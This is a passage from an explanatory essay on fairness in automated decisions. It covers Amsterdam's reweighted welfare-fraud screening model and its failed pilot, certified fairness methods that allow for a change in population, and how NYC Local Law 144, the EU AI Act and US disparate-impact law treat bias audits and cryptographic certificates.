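To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 60 non-Western cases counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the non-Western cases are split evenly between the two labels. The Western cases are also split evenly if the 40 labelled worth investigating count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83. This weighting removes the overall link between nationality and the label from the data the algorithm learns from. The city raised and lowered the weights of the same groups of cases as in this example.

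In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for migration background wouldn't guarantee fairness for smaller groups, such as migrant women.

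The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time the flags had consequences. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

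The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly, but the Pulitzer Center account says a person reviewed every application in parallel. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on earlier figures and is weaker evidence.

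In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, saying he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another year of testing but accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent about €535,000. Stopping the pilot didn't remove the bias, because the city went back to using caseworkers, who had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

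A difference in the share of applicants who need investigating probably explains the excess of flags. A model that wrongly flags 35% of the people who don't need investigating will wrongly flag 17.5% of all applicants if half of them need investigating, and about 33% if only 7% do, even though its error rates for people who do and don't need investigating haven't changed. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was probably too low and that raising it could easily have fixed the excess. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

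Some of the 22% difference may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 3.6 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance even if the model treated men and women equally. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

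### What each kind of check would have found

With a training certificate, the city could have proved that it trained Smart Check on those 3,400 cases with the stated weights. The certificate would have stayed correct throughout the pilot, even while the model flagged the wrong people. An attested property of the training data, such as the share of cases that staff had labelled as worth investigating, would have been more useful. An auditor could have seen that this share was above 50% and compared it with the usual 7%. But neither proof could have established whether staff had applied the labels fairly.

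The city audited the model itself before launch. The first round found a serious bias before the model had affected anybody, but the second cleared a reweighted version that later failed. An auditor would want to know whether the city had tested the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, because those were no longer fresh test data. An outside auditor might also have checked more groups. The city hadn't looked at parenthood, but Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged even before reweighting, and that reweighting made the difference larger.

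Only live monitoring revealed the reversal, after the city had used the model on nearly 1,600 real people. The monitoring measured which applications were flagged, not the final decisions on benefits. According to the Algorithm Register entry, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would carry it out, and a third would decide on the benefit. To find out whether the bias affected the final decision, the city would have had to follow applicants through all three steps.

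When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't recreate its original split between training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model didn't quite match its own bias report. The differences didn't change the conclusions, but committing to a sealed copy of the model and data would have prevented them.

### Guarantees that allow for a change in population

Some researchers have tried to make fairness guarantees hold when the population changes. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, extended the Seldonian approach, in which an algorithm returns a model only if it passes a safety test. Their version covers demographic shift, where some subgroups become more or less common after training. The company supplies the new proportions, or a range that should contain them, and the safety test checks the model against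 the mix of people in that range for which it would be least fair.

With the original rural model, Calder's gap is 30 points times the rural share of group B. If Calder is confident that this share will stay between 10% and 30%, the worst gap is 9 points and the model can pass a 10-point limit, leaving aside sampling error. If the share could be as high as 50%, the worst gap is 15 points and the algorithm should return no solution. So Calder needs a good idea of who will apply, and it has to assume that the people within each subgroup stay the same, for example that rural applicants who use the app resemble the rural customers in its files.

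In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues calculate the highest error rate a model could have in any population within a chosen distance of the training population. They consider only populations in which every group has the same rate of each outcome, which for Calder means that both groups repay equally often. Demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold, so unequal repayment rates can't be the reason if a model treats the groups differently.

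The calculation divides people into subpopulations by group and outcome. Calder has four: good borrowers and defaulters in group A, and the same in group B. If only their shares of the population change, the distance is given by

distance² = 1 − sum of √(old share × new share)

where the sum covers all four subpopulations. This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common.

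For example, Calder's Model 2 had equal approval rates but lent to more than half of the defaulters in group B. It misclassifies 20.7% of the original 1,500 applicants. Of those 1,500, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, and the nearest population with equal repayment rates is about 0.07 away. Calder can't get a certificate for any smaller distance, because no closer population has equal repayment rates.

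At a distance of 0.2, the worst qualifying population is about 46% group A, and 57% of each group repays. Model 2 would be wrong about 25% of these people, so its certified error limit is 25%. Its gap in approval rates between groups, which was zero for the original applicants, would be about 17 percentage points.

Calder can't work out that gap from the certificate, which limits the overall error rate. But Kang and colleagues prove that, as long as repayment rates are equal, neither the demographic parity gap nor the differences in equalized odds can exceed the model's highest error rate in any subpopulation. For Model 2 that rate is 55%, among defaulters in group B, so the proof guarantees only that the gap is no more than 55 points, which is too loose a limit to be much use.

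The limits on overall error are much better. Kang and colleagues tested them on real datasets against 30,000 randomly generated populations. When only the subpopulations' shares changed, the certified limit was close to the worst error they found. It was looser when the people within each subpopulation could also change, but became tighter when they limited how unequal the groups' sizes could become. The method works with any model because it uses only the model's error statistics for each subpopulation.

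Before launch, though, nobody can be sure what distance to allow, especially since the model may discourage some people from applying. And if the two groups repay at different rates, the certificate applies to a population that Calder won't meet. Amsterdam would have had trouble with either method. Its training cases were people whom staff had singled out for investigation, while the model had to screen everyone who applied. Even if the city had predicted the mix of nationalities correctly, it couldn't safely have assumed that applicants of each nationality resembled the people of that nationality in the training data.

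### Why check early at all?

Advocates of checking during training can reply that problems are easiest to fix before launch. If Calder finds during training that a question in its decision tree reveals too much about group membership, it can choose another question and retrain. Finding the problem a year later would mean working out whom it had wrongly refused. Amsterdam's first bias test harmed no applicants, but the pilot exposed people to needless investigations.

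A company can also combine an early check with later ones. OATH starts with a proof on the company's own files, then audits real decisions. If a live audit finds a 12-point gap where the training files showed none, Calder knows to look for a change in its applicants or in how staff use the model. Without the earlier figure, it couldn't tell whether the gap had been there from the start. A proof of the gap's size on the committed training files is enough for this comparison, so Calder wouldn't also need to certify how it trained the model.

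Passing an early fairness test may also make people more willing to go ahead with a model. De Koning said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." In Amsterdam this did limited harm, because the city kept measuring and was prepared to stop. A company that had a certificate but didn't monitor its model in use would have had no reason to stop.

Amsterdam is only one case, and the city reweighted its training data instead of using a certified training method. A better test would follow many models in use, with and without training certificates. Each lender or agency could randomly assign applications to a model trained with a fairness limit or one trained without it. Researchers would measure the same gap on the training files, on fresh test data, in the live scores and in the final decisions. If the models trained with a limit still had smaller gaps in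 the final decisions several years later, that would be strong evidence for certifying training. If the gap on the training files predicted almost nothing about those decisions, regulators would do better to focus on live monitoring.

Such a study would have to be much larger than Amsterdam's pilot. If a model wrongly flags 15% of men and 18.3% of women, the study would need about 2,000 people of each sex, or 4,000 applications for each model, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

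## What laws require and whose data they accept

Amsterdam designed its own checks and decided when to stop. Lenders and employers must also satisfy the law, and laws differ on whose data count as evidence. New York City asks for figures on people a hiring tool has already assessed. The EU's AI Act sets standards for the data a company uses to build and test a system. Under American discrimination law, the relevant data show who got the job or the loan.

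### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools used for hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023.

The details are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For each group, the auditor calculates

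impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

In the rule's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor does the same for men and women, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Asian women.

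When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median, which can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group, the other group's impact ratio for interviews is 4 / 16, or 0.25.

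The law sets no minimum ratio. Another example in the rule describes a tool that scores people for "culture fit" and has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer who published that figure would meet the city's requirements but could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Cen and Alur add that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

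Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The first example shows why the city allowed this. The tool selects 7 of its 17 Native American women, giving an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. All 41 Native American applicants make up only 1.6% of the total, so an auditor could omit the ratio for the entire group. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

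### Whose applicants are in the audit

The city normally requires historical data, meaning data from the tool's use on real candidates. This data reflects the people the tool judges much more closely than a public benchmark would. An employer may use test data, meaning any other data, only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. The audit summary must then explain why historical data wasn't used and how the test data was produced.

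Employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling increases the sample size but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose Calder uses a shared tool to screen job applicants and supplies 300 of the 30,000 records in the pool. The tool selects half of each group at the other employers. At Calder it selects 60 of 150 people from group A and 30 of 150 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is above 0.99.

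In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. They also often couldn't tell how much of a pooled dataset came from the employer that posted the audit. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

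Missing information about race and sex was a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked it for some applicants. The city's example also leaves 250 people of unknown race or sex out of the calculation. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 / 640 and the impact ratio to 0.51. If the tool had selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.27.

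When Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that everyone missing belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. If the missing people resembled the others, the figure was 28%. Auditors are not allowed to fill the gap by guessing people's race from their names, but some do, according to interviews by Groves and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing Work*.

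### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

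An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or has no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios in the study were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, a higher figure partly because each audit contains many ratios. Neither collection is a fair sample of the tools in use. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it, and some thought that many or most tools on the market would fall below 0.8. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence, while the city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

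The city did little to find out more. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. The department hadn't consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

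The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm expects the department to pay more attention to algorithmic decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The audit still has the same weaknesses, because better enforcement of the existing rules would produce more impact ratios without setting a minimum for them.

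### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An employer in New York City chooses and pays its own auditor. The city disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. In practice, the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors, and found that they disagreed about what independence meant. Two worried that taking a fee from the audited company was itself a problem. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited, and two interviewees pointed out that a 2002 American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Another argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' records and therefore the audit. Some employers had asked another of their own departments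 to do the audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) call the field "muddled and imprecise".

The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from only 11 auditors. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Payment also affects access to data. Local Law 144 binds the employer, but the vendor usually controls the model and often holds the records. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary and had to be aggressive to get the data. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers. Some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. An auditor without a legal right to the records depends on the cooperation of the vendor and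 the employer, one of which is paying for the audit.

A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and other economists tried this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and added random rechecks of the auditors' readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on fairness audits, but the incentives look much the same.

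### Europe's rules on data

The EU's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10, which Davenport (2025) quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, applies to training data, validation data (used to choose between candidate models) and testing data. All three must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. The European Commission's summary in *Article 10* shortens this to "free of errors", a standard that no large set of loan files would meet.

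In Europe, Article 10 requires, on paper, that the data be representative of the people on whom the company intends to use the system, and that the company consider the particular place and setting. Calder couldn't satisfy this with ten years of branch files if it planned to use the model on people who apply through an app. But Article 10 sets no limit on the gap between groups.

European privacy law normally restricts the use of data on race and other sensitive characteristics, even to look for bias. The AI Act makes an exception, which a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, widened and moved to a new Article 4a. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, a company may use sensitive data only when it can't find and fix bias without them. If artificial records, anonymised ones or some other substitute would do the job, the company must use those instead. It must also protect any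 sensitive data it uses with strong security.

Before selling or using a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and credit systems, the maker does this itself, with no outside auditor. It tests the system, compiles technical documentation and signs a declaration. If it substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties on high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory and contrasts them with New York's independent audits.

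Once the system is in use, the company must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. National authorities can demand full access to the documentation and all three kinds of data, and in some circumstances to the source code. This is far more access than an auditor in New York can insist on, but authorities use it only if they decide to investigate.

As of December 2026, none of this binds lenders or employers. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so European lenders don't have to follow Article 10 until then. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's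 *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

### American claims about outcomes

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without good reason. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent in a disparate-impact case. In employment, such a case has three steps:

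1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt.

The 0.8 benchmark is a rule of thumb for the first step. Courts also consider statistical significance, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still face a claim.

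The legal analysis depends on what happened to real people. If Calder's hiring tool selected 76% of group A and 62% of group B, a proof that every question in its decision tree stayed under an information cap wouldn't remove the disparity, though it might help Calder explain how it chose the tool. In the final step, the two sides argue about other models Calder could have used, as the monitor did with Upstart's lending model. They need enough access to build or test those alternatives, which a certificate that reveals nothing about the model doesn't provide.

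In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several federal agencies said that existing law applied to automated systems and listed unrepresentative data among the causes of unlawful discrimination. The federal government changed direction in April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close workplace discrimination complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In November, the federal consumer finance regulator proposed to say that the main law on credit discrimination doesn't cover disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

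An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Workers can therefore still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for experts without much help from the federal government.

Some states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover employment, housing, credit and other areas, including decisions made with automated tools. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They don't require employers to test for bias, but courts can consider whether an employer did, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. By July 2026 the state was tightening its scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports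 of Racial Bias* (2026).

Groves and colleagues note that Colorado's rules against algorithmic bias in insurance don't require independent audits. In 2024 the state's legislature also passed a broader law on high-risk AI that would require companies to assess their own systems every year. In 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while legislators argued about rewriting it.

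### Would a certificate count?

No regulator appears to have accepted a zero-knowledge certificate of fairness as proof that a company obeyed one of these laws. The table shows where a training certificate might fit.

| Law | When somebody checks | Who checks | On whose data | Possible use of a training certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Before first use, then yearly | An auditor the employer hires | Past candidates, or test data if there are too few | An optional extra, since the auditor must still calculate impact ratios |
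| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring and credit | Before sale or use, then continuously | Usually the company itself | Training, validation and testing data suited to the intended population | Part of the technical documentation |
| US disparate-impact law | After a complaint or lawsuit | Both sides' experts, then a court | Mainly the people the practice affected | Background evidence about how the company built the model |
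| California's hiring rules | After a complaint or lawsuit | The state's civil rights agency or a court | The people affected, and the employer's own tests | Perhaps evidence of an effort to avoid bias |

The case for accepting certificates is strongest where secrecy hinders an audit. A vendor in New York could commit to its records and prove each impact ratio without handing the records to anyone, which would avoid many of the confidentiality agreements that delay auditors. A valid proof would also rule out simple mistakes, such as one Gerchick and colleagues found in some audits, where a group's selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. They also found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. With a dated public commitment, anyone who had kept a copy of the old audit could confirm that it was genuine.

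Certificates would also take a regulator little work to check. A department that found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 could verify thousands of proofs automatically, leaving its staff free for questions a computer can't settle, such as whether the pool of records was the right one.

These arguments mostly support proofs about outcomes, though, rather than training certificates, which don't contain the selection rates that New York requires. A company that trains with a fairness limit also has to use people's group membership. In the United States, a claimant might cite that use, which the certificate would document, as evidence of disparate treatment.

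Secrecy also has drawbacks for the people affected. Local Law 144 relies on candidates and journalists being able to read the results, and a certificate showing only that the ratio is above 0.8 would give them less information than the present tables. A rejected applicant who sues also needs to question how the employer chose its data. The AI Act already lets authorities demand the data in full, so a proof that hides the data is less useful to them. A regulator that approved a scheme too early could endorse one of the six that Luck and colleagues judged at least partly vulnerable.

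Evidence about training fits most naturally under Article 10, which regulates the data a company trains on. Even there, as in Amsterdam, an attested statistic about the data would be more useful than proof of how the company trained the model.

Cryptographic proofs might gain acceptance without new legislation. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and Davenport leads the working group on data. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. If the data standard listed a cryptographic proof as one way to show that a dataset was representative, companies could use one as soon as that presumption applied.
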